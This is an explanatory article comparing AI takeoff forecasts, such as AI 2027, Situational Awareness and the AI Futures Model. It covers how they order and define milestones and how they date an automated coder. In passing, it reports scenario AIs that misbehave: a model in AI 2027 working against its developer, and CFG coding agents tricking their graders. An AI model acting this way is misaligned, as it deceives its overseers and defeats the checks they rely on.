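# The order of milestones in forecasts of AI takeoff: coder, then AI researcher, then superintelligence

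## The forecasts and the order in which they place their milestones

AI takeoff is the hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would take months or decades, and some doubt that it will happen at all. Since 2024, several of them have published detailed forecasts with dates, and the best-known ones place the milestones in the same order. AI first takes over programming, then the whole job of the AI researcher, and later surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work.

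These accounts are scenario forecasts, stories with dates and quantities that follow one path their writers find plausible. An ordinary forecast instead attaches a probability to an event, or a range to a date. A scenario forces its writers to work through many details. If a company automates its programming in March, they have to decide what its programmers do in April, how much faster the research goes, and what still holds it up. In *AI 2027*, the most discussed example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) defend the form on roughly this ground. They say that describing the whole picture made them notice questions they had overlooked, and that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. They wrote the story one period at a time, scrapped the result and did it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This process doesn't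 make any particular detail likely, and a story with fifty specific turns will get some of them wrong even if its general direction is right.

### AI that improves AI

The forecasts center on AI research because of an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, opens with Good's passage. But Aschenbrenner and his successors reverse Good's order, in which the machine surpasses people at everything before the explosion begins. In their forecasts, an AI only needs to be good at AI research to start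 the explosion, and it becomes superior at everything else as a result.

That activity, AI research and development (AI R&D), is largely a loop. One example is the invention of residual connections, which Aschenbrenner cites to show how simple the big advances can be. A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers, each of which turns its input x into some output f(x). A researcher has the idea that the network would train better if each layer added its input back on, giving f(x) + x. She writes the code for this, then runs it, training one network with the change and one without. Finally, she interprets the result, asking whether the difference is real or just luck, whether it would hold up in a network a thousand times larger, and what she should try next, which starts the loop again.

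An AI that automates programming takes over the coding for experiments and most of the work of running them. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) call these two tasks experiment implementation in *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the *AI 2027* story. They distinguish implementation from experiment selection, which covers having ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. An AI that does a researcher's whole job has to do implementation and selection.

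Running an experiment also takes computing power, or compute, however good the programmer is. An AI company divides its compute between running experiments, training new models and running finished ones. AI improves with more compute and with better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying them. If a company trains its next model with ten times the compute and algorithms ten times as efficient, its effective compute rises a hundredfold. Forecasters count such gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so this is a gain of two. The difference between compute and algorithms matters for takeoff because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, as Kokotajlo and Lifland point out, while a better chip design has to wait for factories.

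### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's sequence is the simplest. It begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he uses here to mean systems about as smart as expert AI researchers and engineers. He thought AI could easily reach or pass that level by the end of 2027 if current trends continued. When he wrote, a leading laboratory had a few hundred people doing such work. He estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million such people, and before long could run them at ten or more times human speed.

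He expects this workforce to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. By his estimate, algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a decade of progress would be five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. He likens this to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. He assumes that something like a million times the research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, mostly because compute for experiments would be scarce.

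Situational Awareness places superintelligence at the end of that year. After that, AI first takes over the cognitive work that early systems could not fully automate, then solves robotics, and over some years speeds up science and industry at large. So the AGI at the start of the takeoff may lack some abilities, but it must be able to do AI research.

Programming is not a separate milestone in this main version, though Aschenbrenner mentions that AIs on the level of junior software engineers will come earlier. It is one in his slower variant, which allows for the last tenth of a researcher's job being hard to automate. There, a "proto-automated-engineer" with blind spots in other areas appears in 2026/27 and speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times. Near-automated researchers follow in 2027/28, doing more than 90% of the job and at least tripling the pace. By 2028/29 progress runs at ten or more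 times the original speed, and superintelligence follows. He treats these dates as approximate. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he expects the tenfold acceleration by 2028 and superintelligence only "by the end of the decade".

### The racing branch of the 2027 story

A newspaper column of April 2025, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, describes Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, writing the order on a whiteboard as SC > SAR > SIAR > ASI. Roughly, a superhuman coder (SC) does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the best researcher's entire job, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is vastly better at that job than any human, and an artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The definitions also include speed and large numbers of copies.

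Kokotajlo wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who reworked the prose, and they published it on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of models. In January 2027 the company's Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste, the skill of deciding what to study and which experiments to run, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. This gap foreshadows the order of the later milestones, in which the coder comes before the AI researcher.

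Agent-3, in March, is the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, and the company's algorithmic progress goes "only" four times faster than it would without AI. The human engineers stay on to manage the copies, since taste has proved difficult to train. By June the speed-up has reached ten, and removing the people would still slow research by half. (The tenfold figure covers algorithms alone. *AI 2027* credits them with about half of normal AI progress and compute with the other half, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, so progress as a whole runs about five times faster.)

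In October 2027, after evidence emerges that its newest model is working against it, OpenBrain must choose between pressing on and slowing down, and the story splits into two endings. A table dates the milestones for the ending in which OpenBrain presses on: superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August, superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) in November and artificial superintelligence (ASI) in December. The last two dates come after the split and apply only to that ending.

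Most of this agrees with the narrative, but two of the dates fit loosely. No superhuman AI researcher appears in the August chapter, which is mainly about Washington and Beijing. Agent-4 is still an "upcoming" system that Chinese intelligence has heard about. It arrives in the next chapter, "September 2027: Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher", where a single copy is already better at AI research than any human. But the August chapter does include a research speed-up of 25 times, exactly the figure that Kokotajlo and Lifland attach to the SAR, so OpenBrain may reach the milestone in August even though the narrative doesn't describe it until September. A month's difference doesn't change the order, but it is a fifth of a five-month gap.

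The December date for ASI is harder to confirm. Agent-5, the November model, is twice as far beyond the best human researcher as that person is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist, which matches the SIAR. It has had no explicit training in other fields, but it can quickly teach itself to exceed top human experts in them. During December it advises officials and gains their trust. *AI 2027* doesn't describe it as far beyond top human geniuses in every field until the entry for mid-2028, about half a year later than the table implies. That entry calls it "wildly superintelligent", which may well be a higher bar than ASI, in which case the December date stands.

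The summary version of *AI 2027* includes a fifth milestone, a "superhuman remote worker", between the SAR and the SIAR. The name suggests an AI that can do ordinary office jobs remotely. If so, AI takes over much general work before the SIAR arrives, and the four-milestone sequence leaves out some overlap between the automation of general work and of AI research.

### The revised ladder, and a plan

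At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecasting model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model starts from a weaker first milestone, the automated coder (AC), which can replace a company's entire coding staff. It then runs through SAR and SIAR as before, adds top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and ends at ASI. The model has three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and the self-improvement that follows once human researchers are obsolete.

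The model's higher milestones are less firmly grounded than its lower ones. The model mainly computes how well AI can automate and speed up AI research, and its makers warn that the conversion from this to general ability is very rough. The position of TED-AI in the sequence therefore depends more on their judgment than on measurement.

The forecast dates changed more than the order of the milestones. The new model predicts full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the previous model did, followed by a slower takeoff. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old model's median. Its simulations range from ASI arriving a few months after SAR to an intelligence explosion that fizzles out until more compute is available. Kokotajlo wrote that he still expected "basically the same sequence of events", perhaps a year or two later.

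The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to hold superintelligence back until 2040; without their intervention it would have arrived in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development in place of a race. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls it a wish list. The plan is poor evidence of how far apart the milestones would naturally fall, since the governments slow the process on purpose. The 2030 date gives some indication of what the AI Futures Project considers a believable default, but it is again a date from a fictional scenario.

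### Scenarios by other writers

The blogger L Rudolf L published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* in early 2025. It begins much like the other forecasts. Writing code "looks solved" by 2026, because it is valuable, purely digital, rich in training data and easy to check. In 2028 the AI company Anthropic uses its own models to build superhuman AIs for coding, mathematics and AI research. After that, the story differs from Kokotajlo's. The automated researchers are vastly superhuman at short tasks but not at research taste, and they often have to wait for expensive experiments. People still make the real strategic decisions in companies and research programmes into the 2030s.

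One reader objected that, by their own calculations, superintelligence would follow less than a year after that point. L Rudolf L answered that AI research does keep accelerating in the story, but that it needs costly experiments. Hardly anything else in the world is limited by a lack of raw intelligence, he argued, so people stop noticing the gains. Both agree that coding comes first and taste later, but they disagree about the size of the last gap and nearly everything that depends on it.

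Mathematics also complicates the order. In L Rudolf L's story, it is automated much as programming was, but faster. By 2027 scientists hand over almost all their theoretical work to AI, a year before superhuman AI researchers arrive. A checkable proof is as good a training signal as a passing test. This is consistent with the four-rung ladder, which only requires that superiority at *everything* come last, but it counts against the looser idea that AI research is the next job to be automated after programming.

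The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios in 2025 in *The future of AI*. They vary in whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capabilities or gives way to a plateau of narrower systems, and in whether one actor or many control the technology. Even in the "Plateau" scenario, coding agents are routine in software teams by mid-2026. But training data runs short, the agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, investors lose confidence, and in one of the two endings general-purpose AI never materializes. In another scenario, "Big AI", agents transform whole sectors but still need human oversight. CFG thus includes a weak form of the coder milestone but allows that the later milestones may not follow.

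The forecasts' agreement on the order is not independent confirmation of it. CFG gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including the 2027 one, while constructing its scenarios. The writers know each other's work and look at the same graphs, which may partly explain why their forecasts share an order.

| Forecast | Date | First milestone | Next milestones | Stated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
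| Situational Awareness, main version | June 2024 | Human-level AI able to do AI research, 2027 | Superintelligence, 2028 | About a year, possibly less |
| Situational Awareness, slower variant | June 2024 | Near-automated engineer, 2026/27 | Near-automated researchers, 2027/28; superintelligence from 2028/29 | About a year per step |
| *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | Early 2025 | Coding looks solved, 2026 | Superhuman coding, maths and AI research, 2028, with research taste behind | About two years, then no sharp jump |
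| *AI 2027*, racing branch | April 2025 | SC, March 2027 | SAR, August; SIAR, November; ASI, December 2027 | 5, 3 and 1 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, median dates | April 2025 | SC, March 2027 (assumed) | SAR, July 2027; SIAR, November 2027; ASI, April 2028 | About 4, 4 and 5 months |
| CFG, "Plateau" | 2025 | Routine coding agents, mid-2026 | General-purpose AI stalls in one of two endings | None |
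| AI Futures Project, revised model | December 2025 | AC | SAR, SIAR, TED-AI, ASI | AC to ASI: 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | July 2026 | — | Superintelligence in 2040 under the plan, 2030 without it | Ten years of deliberate delay |

### Story dates and forecast dates

Two rows of the table come from the same people in the same month but give different dates for superintelligence. The racing branch has it arriving in December 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was April 2028, meaning they thought it was as likely to arrive before that date as after it. Their median assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute afterwards.

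*AI 2027* put the coder in March 2027, earlier than its authors' median forecasts. They explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. At the time of publication, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for the same milestone, and his own median, after allowing for mistakes in the model, was 2030. Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

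The ranges around the medians are very wide, and they widen with each milestone. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, the 80% range for the SAR runs from that same month to March 2028, so the first two milestones might coincide. The range for the SIAR runs from May 2027 to 2034, and the range for ASI runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The forecasters therefore saw roughly a one in ten chance that, even with a superhuman coder in March 2027, superintelligence would not arrive this century. In the story's 2027, AI goes from near-automated engineering to superiority at all tasks within a year. The forecasters give this pace as roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be five times slower or faster, which means anything from ten weeks to five years.

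In the August 2026 AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, host Daniel Filan suggested to Lifland that the scenario's general trajectory and its rough date for superhuman AI, as it looked at the time of writing, were meant as reasonable guesses. On this reading, any one of the stranger events along the way was probably very unlikely.

The forecasters' past accuracy is only limited evidence for their later predictions. Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario foresaw chain-of-thought reasoning, chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Alexander credits the 2027 scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, though as a co-author he is not a neutral judge. These successes come from the part of the forecasts that extends existing trends. Its authors consider the 2027 scenario much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after, because from 2027 the AIs'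 own contribution to research starts to change those trends. All four milestones in the racing branch come after 2026.

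## What each milestone means, and how much of the order follows from the definitions

Much of the definition of a "superhuman coder" (SC) concerns speed and the number of copies a company can run, although the name suggests a level of skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland count an AI as an SC only if the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies for every human researcher, with each copy finishing coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 copies, which on paper could do the work of 900,000 of its best coders, though most projects can't be divided into that many pieces. Speed is measured by how long a task takes, so an AI can meet the requirement by thinking faster or by making fewer mistakes.

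The superhuman coder milestone covers only implementing experiments. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must also choose which experiments to run, and must meet the same requirements for speed and number of copies across the best researcher's whole job.

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must be "vastly better" than the best human, and Kokotajlo and Lifland use the differences between people to say how much better. They take the gap between the company's median researcher and its best one, and place the SIAR twice that far above the best. They measure the gap on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Suppose the best researcher's work is worth five times the median researcher's. Twice that distance is a factor of five applied twice, so the SIAR's work is worth 25 times the best researcher's and 125 times the median's. On an ordinary scale the result would be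 much tamer. The median would be at 1 and the best at 5, a gap of 4, and the SIAR would be at 13, less than three times the best. (Their text also paraphrases the rule as "2 doublings more", which would give 20 times the best in this example, but their calculations use the logarithmic version.)

These figures describe the value of a researcher's labor. They leave out the time everyone spends waiting for experiments, so a company staffed by SIARs wouldn't progress 25 times faster than one staffed by its best people.

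Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the rule to every cognitive task. It is compared with the best and the median professional in the whole field, whereas the SIAR is compared with one company's staff.

### The weaker milestones of December 2025

When the AI Futures Project revised its model, it made a weaker milestone, the automated coder (AC), the headline. An AI is an AC if a present-day AI company with no human coders, running the AI on 5% of its compute, would progress as fast as the same company with its usual human coders and no AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the test as whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

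An SC has to match a far stronger staff, in which every human coder works 30 times faster and has 30 copies. Daniel Filan, interviewing Lifland for AXRP, at first thought the AI needed its 30 copies and extra speed just to equal the ordinary staff, which would have made the SC the weaker milestone. Lifland said only that there were "various reasons" for the switch from SC to AC, and that he still considers AC a fairly strong requirement. One advantage of AC is that it isolates whether a company still needs human coders. An AI could make them unnecessary well before it is fast and cheap enough to be an SC.

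People may still be useful for coding after AC arrives, but Lifland expects coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers, to be very high by then. An AI that can do even the tasks it finds hardest is probably much better than people at most of the others. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the model's median uplift at AC as 32, while Kokotajlo's own estimate is 20.

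The revised definition of SAR also dropped the thirtyfold requirements. Using 1% of the company's compute, an SAR's research taste must be worth as much to a present-day project as the taste of a staff who all match the best researcher. It must also qualify as an AC, using the 5% of compute allowed for coding. The coding budget is larger because companies currently spend more human labor on coding than on choosing experiments.

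For the SIAR, the AI Futures Project now measures the gap in standard deviations. A best researcher at the 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the SIAR is about 9.3 above it. Roughly one person in a hundred quintillion would be that good, so the definition relies on imagining an unlimited supply of researchers from parallel Earths. If the value of researchers follows a lognormal distribution, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025, this is the same rule in different units. In the earlier example, 3.1 standard deviations correspond to a factor of five, and 9.3 to a factor of 125.

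The new milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), also has an exact test. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI compute. A reader who doubted that AI would soon equal expert mechanical engineers asked whether TED-AI covers visual and spatial tasks, and the forecasters confirmed that it does.

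An ASI must do the same 95% of jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as that person is above the median professional. The "median professional" here means the median of everyone who has taken the SAT, the American college admissions test, if all of them had trained for the job. This definition keeps the bar for ASI from depending on how large and selective each profession is.

The SIAR still has a version of that problem, because it is defined relative to the staff of one company, so hiring can move the milestone even if no AI changes. If the company hired so many beginners that its median researcher became half as productive, the best researcher would be ten times as good as the median, up from five, and an SIAR would have to be 100 times as good as the best, up from 25.

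| Milestone | April 2025 definition | December 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | SC: the best coder's skill, 30 times the speed, 30 copies per researcher, 5% of compute | AC: equals the whole human coding staff working without AI, on 5% of compute |
| SAR | The best researcher's whole job, with speed and copies as for SC | The research taste of a staff made up of the best, on 1% of compute; must also be an AC |
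| SIAR | Twice the median-to-best gap above the best, in log terms, with speed and copies as for SC | The same rule in standard deviations, with compute as for SAR; must also be an AC |
| TED-AI | — | Can automate 95% of US remote jobs, and any 10% of them on half of US AI compute |
| ASI | Twice the median-to-best gap above the best professional, at every cognitive task | The same rule, at 95% of US remote jobs |

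### AGI, remote workers and automated researchers

*Situational Awareness* uses looser terms. In the chapter "From GPT-4 to AGI", Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher/engineer by 2027. "Researcher/engineer" spans both AC and SAR, but an AI that can replace the engineers can't necessarily replace the researchers, and the AI 2027 scenario puts five months between the two. Aschenbrenner needs the distinction less because his argument starts once AI can do the entire job.

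Readers have matched Aschenbrenner's term for this system, AGI, to different milestones. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes it as a drop-in replacement for a remote machine-learning researcher or engineer, which is close to the revised SAR. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, describes it as technology that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level, which is closer to TED-AI. If AGI is a SAR, AI research comes first and general ability follows from it, but if AGI is a TED-AI, it already has general ability when the explosion begins.

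Aschenbrenner also expects something like a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could onboard much like a new remote employee. It would need the breadth of a TED-AI but much less skill, since ordinary employees aren't top experts. It doesn't exactly match any of the milestones, and it could arrive before or after a SAR.

Other definitions of AGI don't help much. OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Dean Ball argued Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition or came close, and that she and others disagreed. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term, except as a vague label for the whole set of milestones. But its 2026 updates also plot forecasts for "AGI", and there the term means TED-AI.

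### What the definitions settle

Some of the order follows from the definitions. Coding is part of AI research, so an AI that does all of AI research better than anyone must also be able to code. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore conclude that an SC can't come after a SAR. AI research is itself a cognitive task, so an AI that far surpasses people at every cognitive task has at least a SAR's skill.

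This is only a weak order, meaning that a SAR can't come before the first SC but the two can arrive together. If coding is the last research skill that AI acquires, the first SC will already be a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this a 15% chance. The definitions don't determine how likely a tie is, or how long the gap will be if there is one.

The milestones also don't always nest. An AI that meets the December 2025 definition of a SAR may be too slow or need too much compute to count as an SC, so the rule that SC can't come after SAR holds only if both definitions come from the same version. Compute limits matter for the general milestones too. A TED-AI is allowed to use half of the country's AI compute to do a tenth of its remote jobs, while a SAR has to achieve its research taste with at most 1% of one company's compute. An AI could therefore have all the skill of a SAR but use far too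 much compute to count as one.

An AI could meet the definition of either SIAR or TED-AI without meeting the other, so the AI Futures Project is making a prediction when it lists SIAR first. An AI that is far beyond the best AI researchers but mediocre at law and medicine is an SIAR but not a TED-AI. If an AI instead equals the top experts in every field, including AI research, but isn't far ahead of them in any, it is only a TED-AI.

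The 95% threshold leaves an odder gap. AI researchers hold much less than 5% of American remote jobs, so an AI could technically meet the definition of a TED-AI, or even an ASI, while being very bad at AI research. The forecasters clearly don't intend this. "Virtually all" tasks is a sensible standard for general ability, but the argument from nesting strictly holds only if the standard is "all" tasks.

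Everything else about the order is an empirical claim. The forecasts assume that AI will automate coding clearly before research taste, that it will take over AI research before most other intellectual work, and that each milestone will bring the next one soon after. The definitions don't require any of these assumptions. If AI mastered coding and research taste at the same time, SC and SAR would share a date. If AI took over accounting, law and most office work first, superiority at everything would still come last. The order would also be the same whether the milestones were three months or thirty years apart. Mathematics and hacking are not milestones, so AI could master either at any time without changing the order.

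### Systems that fit the ladder badly

The milestones suit an AI whose abilities rise more or less together. An AI with excellent judgment about experiments but poor coding skills would not be an SC or an AC, nor would it be a SAR, since a SAR must also do the coding. With human programmers writing its code, it could still speed up research a great deal before the company reached any milestone, because research taste multiplies the value of every experiment in the revised model. Taste that is five times better gets five times as much out of the same experiment compute. Once the AI's coding caught up, AC and SAR would arrive at the same time. The weak order would hold, but it would leave out that the AI's research judgment became excellent before its coding did.

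An AI that codes superbly but misreads what its manager wants does not qualify as a superhuman coder (SC). Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, one of the SC's tasks is to write code that faithfully captures the managing scientist's intent. Brendan Halstead, the newest of the three forecasters, suggests in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, whether the AI reasons soundly and does what people intend) could be the bottleneck for AC.

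Real systems already show some of this unevenness. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AIs completing very large software engineering (SWE) projects when the results are easy to check, because they can keep trying until the tests pass. On many other tasks, poor judgment and unnoticed mistakes hold them back.

If coding includes judgment about what a project needs, it begins to overlap with research taste. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), doesn't separate the two, and regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves. Forecasters who count more of this judgment as coding will put AC later and leave SAR where it was, which shrinks the gap they are trying to predict even though the AIs are no different.

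An AI that beats engineers at most tasks but does badly at a few essential ones is the hardest to classify. Suppose AI does 95% of a company's coding almost instantly, and people do the remaining 5% at their old pace. The work now takes a twentieth of the time, an uplift of 20. Whether the AI is an AC depends on how fast it could do the whole job without the people. If it takes ten times as long as they did on the remaining tasks, the job takes half as long as it took people without AI. The company would then rather lose its engineers than its AI, so the AI is an AC. If it takes forty times as long, the job takes twice as long as it took people without AI, so the company would rather keep its engineers, and the AI isn't an AC. An AI that can't do those tasks at all isn't an AC either, however much it speeds up the engineers.

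A reader of the Q1 update asked whether it would count as automated coding if AI made development 10 or even 100 times faster, but some unsolved problem meant that the engineers had to stay. By the definition it wouldn't, although the company would feel most of the practical effects.

In Kwa's model, such tasks may never run out, because the automated share of AI R&D follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. The AI Futures Model gives its curve for coding a ceiling of 105%, a number Kwa finds somewhat arbitrary. A share above 100% has no meaning in itself, but the higher ceiling lets the curve reach 100% at a finite level of ability, where AI can do all the coding. At that level, the same curve with a ceiling of 100% would be at about 95%. The two curves would be hard to tell apart using data on today's systems, but the one with the 100% ceiling, taken literally,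 never reaches an AC.

The forecasters reply that a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave people permanently better than AI at some important coding tasks, which they consider unrealistic. That's a good argument for a ceiling above 100%, but not for 105% in particular. With a ceiling of 101% and the same steepness, AI would have to progress about 1.5 times as far past the halfway point as it would with 105% before it could do everything.

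Kwa's results also suggest that automating the last percent of the work may matter less than the definition implies. His formula for the speed-up from automation is one divided by the share of work left to people, so when AI does 99% of the work and people are the bottleneck on the rest, the speed-up is a factor of 100. His model predicts 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035 without full automation or any separate boost from superhuman taste. A company in that position would be changing very quickly even though it had not reached the first milestone.

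### Thresholds that are hard to observe

The same reader asked how anyone would know that AC had arrived. The definition describes a choice between laying off every engineer and giving up AI, which no company is likely to face. Less drastic experiments are difficult too. Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said uplift had become hard to measure because programmers no longer want to work without AI. Lifland conceded that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI would have to be to count as an automated coder.

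The forecasters have responded by changing how they estimate AC. They originally based their estimate on time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, but it was unclear which length would correspond to AC, or whether any finite length would. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, and their figures for the uplift that corresponds to AC are at least fairly close together. This makes the threshold less vague, but they still have to measure uplift.

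The forecasters can also point out that their model doesn't require a sudden change at any milestone. The same equations run from start to finish, and the milestones divide the result into stages where different effects dominate. Blurry boundaries between stages therefore do little harm to the model. They are more of a problem for anyone checking the forecast afterwards, particularly when the predicted gaps are a few months long and people could disagree by that much about when AC arrived.

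Cotra has proposed a different set of milestones, based on how much progress would suffer without people. As she explains in Planned Obsolescence, removing all the people from any major industry has always reduced its output to zero, because machines such as tractors still needed people to run them. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can keep it going without people, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would speed up progress, as in chess, where a human partner now hinders a computer.

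AC is close to Cotra's parity, but it covers only coding and limits compute. Her milestones are better suited to AI with uneven abilities, because they don't require it to match people at each part of the job. At parity, people may still be better at many important subtasks. The AI with brilliant taste and poor code could get credit for its taste, provided it could write code at all.

Cotra expects nobody to notice when AI reaches adequacy, the point at which AIs could only just keep AI research going on their own, because no company would hand its research over to them at that point. When she wrote, she thought AI hadn't reached adequacy, though she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that it had. Her earlier definition of full automation was that a leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a number she calls pretty arbitrary. She warns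 that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

Cotra guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. The shortening gaps are consistent with the claim that each step speeds up the next. Her ladder has no separate step for coding, so it doesn't support the idea that coding comes clearly before taste.

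She applies the same three steps to AI production, meaning the chip factories, power plants and everything else that AI needs to exist. This adds physical work, which the AI Futures Project's milestones leave out. An ASI, as the group defines it, could outclass everyone at 95% of remote jobs and still depend on people to build its chips and keep the power on. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone to mark the end of that dependence, when an AI population could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks it may never happen.

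## Estimating when AI can replace human programmers

Forecasters estimate when an automated coder (AC) will arrive by picking a measure that rises as AI gets better at programming, extending the trend, and judging what level would be enough to replace human programmers.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Their first measure, time horizon, comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on various software tasks and ran AI systems on the same ones. They then fitted a curve for each system, plotting its success rate against the time the tasks took people. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

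In *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement that dates the first milestone of *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started from the stricter 80% horizon, which is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. The longest at the time was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one.

They also had to estimate how long a horizon a superhuman coder (SC) needs. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% range from 1 month to 1,200 years, counting 2,000 working hours as a year. He thought a 6-month horizon would probably be enough for a company's real work, since an AI that fairly consistently finishes six-month tasks should be able to handle large coding projects. He raised the figure because METR's tasks are easier than real ones. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring,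 and the people METR timed were competent but new to the code. On problems from METR's own codebase, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff, so a task rated at an hour might take an insider only a few minutes.

Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, chose 1.5 months. He pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored the same way, so AI might overtake programmers at many tasks long before its own horizon reached years.

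Going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes a little over 16 doublings. If growth is exponential, with each doubling taking 4.5 months, this takes 73 months, until spring 2031. The forecasters gave similar weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6. The same doublings then take 37 months.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
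|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | 42 | 28 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

The top of Lifland's range for the required horizon is about 15,000 times the bottom. Moving from the bottom to the top delays the coder milestone by more than five years if growth is exponential, but by 13 months if it is superexponential.

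The forecasters then added about four months for the coder to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release. They also moved the date earlier because AI would help speed up AI research along the way. The AI Futures Project later reported that, with Lifland's inputs at their medians, the model gave January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. Without that speedup, the same calculation gives dates about a year and a half later on the first curve and nearly three years later on the second.

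### Whether the horizon goes to infinity

Lifland expects superexponential growth mainly because some future AI should beat the best people at tasks of any length. He argued on AXRP that such an AI would succeed at almost everything, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point the time horizon has to grow faster than exponentially. He also thinks that long tasks need few extra skills. An AI has a lot to learn between one-minute tasks and five-minute tasks, but one that can manage a hundred-year project already knows how to plan and catch its own mistakes, so it would have little more to learn for a five-hundred-year project.

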